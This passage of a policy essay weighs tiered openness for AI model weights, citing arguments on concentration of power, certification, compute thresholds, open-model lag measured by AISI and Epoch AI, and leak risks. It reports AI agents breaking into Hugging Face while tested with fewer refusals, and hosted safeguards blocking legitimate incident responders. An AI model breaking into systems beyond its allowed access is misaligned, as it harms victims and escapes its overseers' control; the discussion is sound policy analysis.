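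Research suffers more the further the open tier falls behind. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* estimates that open models trailed closed ones by about three to five months in July 2026. Findings about models that close to the frontier will probably carry over fairly well, but studying a speech transcriber of any size would reveal little about a leading assistant.

### Control by a few firms

Howard was responding to a 2023 white paper, *Frontier AI Regulation*, that proposed safety standards and possibly licences for developers of the most capable general models. He considers two possible futures:

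- AI stops improving before it becomes dangerous. Licensing was then unnecessary, and its main effect is to protect some large companies from competition.
- AI becomes the most powerful technology in history. The few people with full access to the models then have an enormous advantage over everyone who has to use a restricted service.

In the second future, the advantage would also grow, because people with full access could use their models to build better ones. Howard thinks such large differences in power have historically led to violence and subjugation. The essay in AI Frontiers raises a more everyday concern, that workers and small businesses would have to "rent their digital plows from a handful of companies".

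Publishing weights spreads power unevenly, because a company with 100,000 chips can do far more with a downloaded model than a household with one chip. The essay concedes that if progress depends on spending ever more on training, only a few well-funded firms will be able to build leading open models, and that they may not give them away for long. Users would then still depend on a few companies, though they could keep the models already published.

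Howard also argues that control is futile, because weights are easy to steal and large organisations can afford to train their own models. He thinks attempts at control would still concentrate power, because thieves and the very rich would get full access while everyone else who obeyed the law would not.

The objection is most convincing on price. Xataka cites OpenRouter figures showing that output from GPT-5.5 costs 150 times as much as output from the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash. The two models aren't equally capable, so nobody would save that much on a difficult job. But a rule that kept the successors of such models closed would remove much of the pressure on hosts to cut prices. According to The Indian Express, even Amodei agrees that open weights strengthen competition, at least for some uses.

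Howard's fear of a dangerous imbalance of power is harder to assess. It is realistic only if AI becomes extremely powerful, which is also when publishing a model would be most dangerous. Evidence that AI will be powerful therefore strengthens both sides' arguments, and the choice depends on whether a few companies or many strangers would do more harm with such AI.

### Certification

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that once a model reaches a certain level of capability, its developer should have to certify some of its alignment properties. Xataka, drawing on an analysis by VentureBeat, objects that this is easy for developers of closed models and impossible for developers of open ones. The developer of a closed model controls every copy, while anyone can remove the safeguards from an open one.

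Howard made much the same point in 2023, arguing that if two developers trained identical models on identical data and only one published the weights, the open model could never come with the same safety guarantees. The essay in AI Frontiers says that several American states have considered making developers liable for what others do with their models. Many of these rules exempt models that took little money or computing to train, but a developer that exceeds the limits faces open-ended liability without clear instructions on how to comply, which the essay calls a "regulatory cliff".

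Open developers may have little influence over the certificate. Amodei also wants an antitrust exemption so that American labs can coordinate on safety. Xataka points out that Mistral, a French developer of open models, would not be part of those discussions but could still be subject to the rules.

Supporters of certification can reply that the unequal burden reflects a real difference. If an open developer can't promise that its safeguards will stay in place, a fair rule shouldn't pretend that it can. Whether the rule is also reasonable depends on what the developer has to show:

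| What the developer has to show | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks a dangerous ability, even after fine-tuning | Testable before release | Testable before release |
| The safeguards will stay in place | Achievable if the weights don't leak | Impossible to guarantee |
| The developer can suspend users who misuse the model | Achievable | Impossible on other people's computers |

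A rule based on the first requirement would let an open developer release a model by showing that it is too weak to be dangerous, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss. A closed developer whose model failed that test could comply through the other two requirements instead, so only closed developers could offer models with dangerous abilities.

Amodei's certificate would be harder for an open developer to obtain, because alignment tests don't carry over well to modified copies. The cost of testing would also be a greater burden for a small company than for OpenAI. Governments could offset this by paying for smaller developers' tests.

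### Whether the line would tighten

Lambert worries that even a modest restriction would lead to stricter ones. In July 2026, officials were reportedly discussing an order that would probably cover only Chinese models and government users, but he wrote that "this is how the dominoes start to fall". He thought the most likely next step was for the US to ban or indefinitely delay any open model clearly more capable than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2.

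He also expects officials to raise the limit more slowly for open models than for closed ones, partly because closed models are easier to secure and partly because their developers have better lobbyists. Suppose both limits start at the same level, and each year officials raise the closed limit by 12 months' worth of progress and the open limit by six. After three years, the open limit is 18 months behind the closed one, even though officials have raised it every year.

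Howard expects restrictions to be hard to undo once somebody profits from them. He borrows the example of leaded petrol, which solved a real engine problem but stayed in use because it was so profitable, even though less harmful solutions existed.

Recent history is more mixed. The European Commission's final compute threshold was looser than the one in its draft, and the Trump administration withdrew both the export rule on model weights and its own order against Anthropic's models.

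Lambert thinks open models are especially vulnerable because no large company has enough at stake to defend them. Twelve days after he published that argument, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta signed the open letter. These companies support open models for now, but they might lose interest if their business plans changed.

A legislature could guard against gradual tightening by having every restriction expire after, say, 18 months unless the regulator justified it again with new tests. A determined government could still renew a bad rule, but officials would have to defend it in public instead of leaving it in place.

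### Who has to prove what

According to the essay in AI Frontiers, governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that they can't reduce in a less burdensome way. Regulators need estimates of how likely and how serious a harm is, and they also need to know how confident they can be in those estimates. The essay cites the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which found that AI's effect on the balance between cyber attackers and defenders was still unclear.

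Howard would regulate how people use models instead of how developers build or share them. A person who causes harm with a general tool would be liable, and the toolmaker usually wouldn't be. He would also require companies to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and would secure dangerous equipment such as DNA printers. He admits this could be a big job, but thinks it would be smaller and less intrusive than controlling the world's computers.

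The main weakness of waiting for proof is that a developer can't take back published weights. Suppose that publishing a model brings benefits worth 1 unit but carries a probability p of a disaster that costs 1,000 units. Publishing is worthwhile on average if

p × 1,000 < 1

so p has to be below 0.1%. If the best available evidence can only place p somewhere between 0.01% and 1%, it doesn't settle the question. The decision then depends on whether the developer has to show that p is low or the regulator has to show that it is high.

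Liability doesn't solve this, because someone willing to release a virus is unlikely to be deterred by a lawsuit.

The letter's signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Taken literally, that would require regulators to wait until a release had hurt someone. The standard in AI Frontiers is more workable, because tests of dangerous abilities can provide fairly strong evidence before release.

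Some of the essay's evidence is out of date. Its August 2025 judgment that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages is hard to maintain for hacking now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face. But those agents didn't run on published weights, so the attack is evidence that AI can be dangerous, not that open models add to the danger.

Lambert also questions whether a restriction would achieve anything. Like Amodei, he thinks a US ban on Chinese models would do little to stop criminals from using them. He doubts that hosted models are as secure as their developers suggest, since outsiders gained unauthorised access to Mythos during its limited early release. An assessor should therefore ask for evidence both that the model is dangerous and that a closed tier would reduce harm.

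### Defenders' access and the Hugging Face attack

The letter's signatories argue that defenders need models comparable to their attackers', and the attack on Hugging Face that same month gave them an example.

OpenAI's agents left a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that its staff first tried to analyse the log with leading models through commercial APIs. Their requests contained real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards, which couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, blocked them. The staff then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on the company's own servers. With AI, they did in hours what would usually take days, and the attack data and credentials never left the company.

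In a later report, Hugging Face identified the hosted models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that it had been testing the attacking models with fewer refusals than usual.

People drew different lessons from the episode. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that open models let his staff work "without asking anyone's permission". David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones perform without difficulty. Delangue's business depends on open models, but his company's disclosure is more cautious than either man's comments. In it, Hugging Face describes the episode as "not an argument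 against safety measures on hosted models" and advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own servers before an attack.

That advice seems sound, because the case shows that safeguards can block a legitimate defender in an emergency and that a model on the defender's own computers is a useful backup. The case also counts against a narrow open tier in particular, because GLM-5.2 is a general-purpose model and a strict generality criterion would have kept its weights private. The Internet Storm Center at SANS, a security training organisation, similarly warns in *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* that defenders shouldn't assume their tools will work on real attack material.

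But vetted hosted access might have worked too. In July, Anthropic already had a program through which defenders could apply for fewer blocks on Opus and Sonnet. Hugging Face doesn't mention having applied, and applying during the attack would probably have been too slow. In early October, Anthropic aimed to answer applicants within seven business days. At that pace, a request sent on Monday 13 July would have received an answer by 22 July, six days after Hugging Face published its disclosure. Anthropic has since set a two-day target for its basic level of access, which it says covers incident response. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its program only after the attack.

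A defender approved in advance could avoid most of this delay, but would still have to send the attack data to another company. Regulators could also let vetted defenders download a restricted model before an emergency, though one of them might leak it.

Hugging Face is an unusual victim because it had the servers and expertise to run a large model at short notice, which many hospitals and small firms lack. These attackers also weren't using open weights, so the case can't show whether open weights help defenders more than attackers overall.

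A month earlier, defenders had lost access to hosted models in a different way, when the US government restricted Anthropic's most advanced ones. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports that security leaders, including some at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos, complained that the restriction hurt defenders more than attackers. Their experience supports the argument that relying on a hosted model is risky. But they were asking the government to restore access to a hosted model, so many defenders evidently find hosted access valuable.

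### Which advocates would accept a tier

Advocates of open models disagree about whether any test should be able to keep a model closed:

| Advocate | Position on restricting open models | What they would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Howard | Opposes licensing models at all | Liability for harmful uses, disclosure, and protection of sensitive infrastructure |
| Lambert | Opposes a ban, but thinks very capable open models need some policy | Possibly a ceiling, if countries agreed on it globally |
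| Signatories of the July letter | Oppose "premature restrictions" | Protections tied to demonstrated harms |
| AI Frontiers | Favours openness by default | Independent tests before release, and restriction as a last resort |

Howard's position rules out tiered openness in principle. He thinks nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is safe, any more than they can for a computer or a pen, so testing the model itself is misguided. Lambert's objection is more practical. He doubts that one country's restrictions could work.

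The position in AI Frontiers is compatible with assigning models to tiers by hazard. A developer would get an outside evaluation, share the results with a government testing institute and document its reasons for publishing. Most models would qualify for the open tier, but the government could restrict one that posed a severe risk if it had no less burdensome way to reduce that risk. This approach differs from Amodei's proposal mainly in who bears the burden of proof when the results are unclear.

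According to a news report that Lambert quotes, Reflection AI, an American developer of open models, asked in June 2026 for capability-based exemptions from a planned government review. The company had a direct interest in the outcome because it hadn't yet released a public model. Exempting less capable models would in effect create an open tier, with more capable models subject to review. The law firm Mishcon de Reya likewise recommends rules based on capability and risk instead of openness alone.

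The letter is vague enough for people with very different views to sign it. OpenAI signed it while keeping its best models behind an API, so it evidently doesn't think that defending open weights commits a company to publishing everything. Mozilla and Hugging Face signed the same text, so their signatures don't show whether they would accept a tier based on how hazardous models prove to be in testing.

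## Restriction advocates' objections to any open tier

Advocates of stricter controls on AI worry that an open tier would allow too much to be released. A model that is safe when published could later become part of a general-purpose model or an agent. Taken to its conclusion, this is an argument against publishing any weights, but even the best-known restrictive plans allow narrow models.

### What the strictest plans would allow

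The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for the United States and China to lead. Its main limits depend on training compute. The models in the table show where the limits would fall, using estimates from Epoch AI:

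| Training compute, in FLOP | Proposed rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed | One billion parameters trained on 1.6 trillion tokens |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the training | Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model (4.3 × 10²³) |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited, with some exceptions | gpt-oss-120b (4.9 × 10²⁴) |

The treaty would also cap further training of existing models at 10²³ FLOP. These limits apply to training models, not to publishing them. The treaty's technical body could exempt self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other uses it considered safe, even above 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that the treaty explicitly permits narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation, while restricting research that advances general abilities towards superintelligence.

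ControlAI, an advocacy group, published *A Narrow Path* in 2024 as a plan to prevent human extinction from AI for at least 20 years. A critic, starship006 (2024), lists the plan's four conditions: no AI that improves other AI, no AI that can break out of its environment, no "unbounded" AI, and a limit on general intelligence that keeps systems below superhuman level at general tasks. The critic calls these conditions fairly costly and expects the necessary policies to be unpopular. A narrow model that identifies birds would meet all four conditions. But one that designed better training methods for other models might break the first, so being narrow doesn't guarantee that a model meets them.

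Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, said in 2023 that there was a 20% probability that AI would turn out catastrophic. According to the Centre for Future Generations, the *International AI Safety Report*, which he chairs, has warned that future open-weight releases are likely to help even moderately skilled people with cyberattacks or biological experiments. This warning is a reason to keep hazardous models closed, but not to oppose every open release. Because the report is a joint assessment by many experts, it doesn't establish which release rule Bengio himself would choose.

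Toh and Jain also keep an open tier in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, because an altered version of a weak model can do only limited harm.

### Mistakes that nobody can recall

Because published weights stay public, even rare mistakes add up. Suppose that each release has an independent 1% chance of being a dangerous model that assessors passed by mistake. After 100 releases, the chance of at least one such mistake is

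1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If better testing cuts the error rate to 0.1%, the chance falls to about 10%, but it climbs back to 63% after 1,000 releases. A regulator can make the same mistakes with a hosted model, but can then order the developer to withdraw it.

Scher and colleagues also argue that if a trained model could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would have to control the use of AI as well as its training. For published weights, this could mean monitoring people's own computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is feasible for consumer machines, and think it would be morally undesirable anyway. A single bad release could therefore force a government to choose between a serious danger and very intrusive surveillance.

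The calculation exaggerates the problem for an open tier of narrow models because it treats all releases alike. Most would be far below a dangerous level, and assessors could spend most of their time on the few that came close to it. If they misjudged a bird identifier, the consequences would probably be mild.

A released model can also become less dangerous over time, even if copies of it are permanent. For example, a model that can break into the software of 2026 becomes less useful to attackers as people repair that software. Irreversibility is therefore a strong reason for caution about models near a hazard limit, especially in biology, but a weak reason to close models that could do only minor harm at worst.

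### What a release test can miss

Assessors test a model with the tools they have, and better tools may later get more out of the same weights. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) faced this problem when it tested the open-weight GLM-5.2 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 kept pace with the closed model Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

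AISI couldn't tell from such results whether a model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. If the problem was sustaining the plan, better agent software might take GLM-5.2 further without any change to its weights. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them.

Further training could reveal more too. Scher and colleagues fear inventions that make much better use of fine-tuning, or of extra computation when a model runs, because these could arrive with little warning. Their treaty would limit further training, but the limit is loose for a large sparse model. Someone could fine-tune Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, which uses about 95 billion parameters at a time, on

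10²² ÷ (6 × 95 billion) ≈ 17.5 billion tokens

without needing anyone's approval. That is more than 50 times the amount of text O'Brien and colleagues used when they tried to restore filtered knowledge to their much smaller models. Even this strict treaty therefore couldn't make a published model safe if it was dangerous after modest changes.

The objection is most convincing for small general-purpose models, which may score poorly today because they are bad at planning or using tools. A speech transcriber has much less hidden ability. Merging or routing could make it part of a more general system, but most of that generality would come from another model or from the system's designer.

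### How closely open models follow

Restriction advocates can also point out that abilities confined to closed models soon appear in open ones. Epoch AI measured this delay with an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch found the best open-weight model and the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better than it. The gap between the two dates averaged four months.

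This comparison is generous to open models. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead at least 5% of the time. If the open model's main score had to be higher, the lag would grow to six months.

AISI measured only hacking ability. It gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws in software, with five attempts at each. It also used simulated networks to test whether they could carry out a whole attack. In each case it looked for an earlier closed model with similar results and compared the release dates:

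| Test | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index | The best available each day | 4 months on average, or 6 on the stricter comparison |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI's simulated company network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI's simulated company network | DeepSeek V4-Pro | More than 7 months |

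AISI's headline range of four to seven months comes from GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two models. On the network test, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and wasn't among the best at hacking even then. AISI trusts the short tasks more than the network test because it had only a few simulated networks, and these lacked the active defenders a real attacker might face.

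AISI says its results support no conclusions about other abilities, because it didn't test any. This caution is justified, since the lag varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page of short summaries, reports a lag of about seven months in understanding photographs of furniture assembly, compared with four months on the general index.

A short lag can also mean a large difference in ability when progress is fast. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model had already reached 60.

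Open models may trail closed ones by longer than Epoch AI's figure. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers concentrate on the public ones, and that companies don't release all their best models. A forum post, *How far behind are open models?*, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also says private tests may exaggerate the gap because testers often run open models through outside hosts, which can make them perform worse.

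Later cyber results point to a somewhat longer lag. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint British and American test of how well models could exploit 41 flaws in part of the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models. In October, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on its cyber index. These tests differ from AISI's, so they don't show that the gap has widened.

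All these figures come from a system that lets developers publish leading general-purpose models. A strict generality criterion would prevent that. The short lag therefore shows how little the present system holds back, and does not predict what would leak from an open tier of narrow models. It is better evidence against tiers that would let developers publish any general model once it was a few months old.

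### Broad ability in small models

A limit on size can fail even if no large model enters the open tier. In June 2024 Google published Gemma 2 9B, which has nine billion parameters. It scores 119.5 on Epoch AI's index, while the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 121.8, and the margins of error overlap. Epoch AI estimates that Gemma took about a fiftieth of GPT-4's training compute. In one year, a model small enough to run on a personal computer had roughly matched the general ability of a leading hosted model. However, the original GPT-4 of March 2023 scores 126.0, so the result depends partly on which version is used for comparison.

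Epoch AI found in August 2025 that this was a general pattern, with models that fit on consumer graphics chips matching the frontier within a year.

Distillation is one way to make a small model broader. The Gemma comparison doesn't show how much distillation contributed, because developers were also improving their data and training methods.

People can distill even a hosted model by training a smaller one on its answers, though the hosted model's developer can suspend customers who collect answers in bulk. Nobody can limit how many answers people collect from a model with open weights, so each general model in the open tier could help developers build smaller ones.

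A low compute limit would only delay this. Gemma took 43 times as much compute as Scher and colleagues would allow without approval. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, as they assume, an equally good model would fall below the limit after

log 43 ÷ log 3 ≈ 3.4 years

or in late 2027. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research into more efficient training as well.

Distillation may copy everyday abilities better than dangerous ones. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did comparatively badly at exploiting software flaws. Hosted models often refuse requests for attacks, so they may provide few examples to learn from. But this is only one possible explanation for one model's results.

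Testing the small model itself is a more reliable safeguard, both here and against other ways of staying under a compute limit. A strict open tier of narrow models would also provide no general model to learn from, although developers could still use general models that are already published.

### The skills an open tier keeps alive

Open models also give people practice. Someone who fine-tunes a bird identifier learns methods useful for larger models, and programmers write software to compress and run whatever models are available. If the weights of a dangerous model leaked, these people could use it sooner than a public that had only used hosted services.

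Scher and colleagues would restrict research into more efficient training and into spreading training across many locations, which would make training harder to monitor. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the restricted research. But they want the restrictions kept as narrow as possible, and they would let anyone train models below 10²² FLOP without supervision. They evidently don't consider ordinary practice with small models too dangerous to allow.

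Restriction advocates may object that open releases spread skills that speed up later releases. This objection is weak against an open tier of narrow models, because closing that tier would remove few of those skills. Universities would still teach machine learning, companies would still train models, and the existing software would remain available. The objection is more serious for large open models, because running and modifying them requires more specialised knowledge. It would be hard to measure how much either kind of release speeds up later ones.

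### Margins, delays and reviews

A regulator can reduce most of these risks without closing every model, for example by setting a wide safety margin that keeps a model closed if it comes anywhere near the prohibited level. Such a margin works best for narrow models, because their worst use is easier to estimate. For a general model, it would have to cover unknown future tools, so it could easily block the release of safe models.

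Delaying release gives defenders more time. Requiring every open model to wait until a year after the first closed model of equal hacking ability would add five to eight months to the lag AISI measured for GLM-5.2. AISI describes the existing lag as preparation time for defenders with access to the best closed models.

But the extra time helps only if fixes reach users. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working exploits for about $1,000 each, after the fixes became public but before users received the update. Software companies would need to deliver updates faster as well as find more flaws.

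Periodic review lets a regulator correct its rules, but for an open tier it mainly protects against repeating a mistake. MIRI's treaty has a review conference every three years, which would be far too slow for a field where open models can catch up within months. The head of its technical body could lower a compute threshold immediately, for up to 30 days without further approval. That would stop new training, but it couldn't recall weights that developers had published under the old threshold.

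Capable open models already exist, so releasing another narrow model, such as a bird identifier, adds almost nothing to what people can build. Scher and colleagues concede that governments can't feasibly stop people from using weights that are already public. This is a good argument against closing the narrow tier, but it doesn't justify publishing stronger general models. If open models stopped improving, defenders could prepare for a fixed set of abilities instead of a new one every few months.

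Testing open models is also compatible with allowing most of them. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but argues there is no reason to exempt them from requirements to reduce risk.

### When a leak defeats the rule

No version of tiered openness will be leakproof. Whether a leak matters depends on what the rule is supposed to achieve.

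Suppose a regulator keeps a model closed for 12 months so that hospitals and banks can repair their software, but a distilled copy appears after eight. If the repairs take six months, the rule has still worked. If the repairs take ten, the hospitals and banks are exposed for two months, which is bad but better than no delay. If the repairs take two years, the rule would have failed even without the copy.

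The harm a leak could do also depends on how many people need the model and how much computing they need. A commenter on *We have no plan for preventing loss of control* points out that open weights give weaker groups access to a model but not the chips to run it on a large scale. A leak might therefore do limited harm if an attack needs thousands of copies running at once. But getting instructions for a weapon and help with laboratory mistakes takes very little computing, so one malicious person with a leaked copy could defeat a rule meant to prevent such help.

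Scher and colleagues at MIRI think that nobody anywhere can be allowed to build superintelligence even once, so slowing its spread would achieve little after the first system existed. On that view, any open tier that led to superintelligence would be unacceptable. They still accept unsupervised training below 10²² FLOP, because models trained with so little compute have so far seemed harmless.
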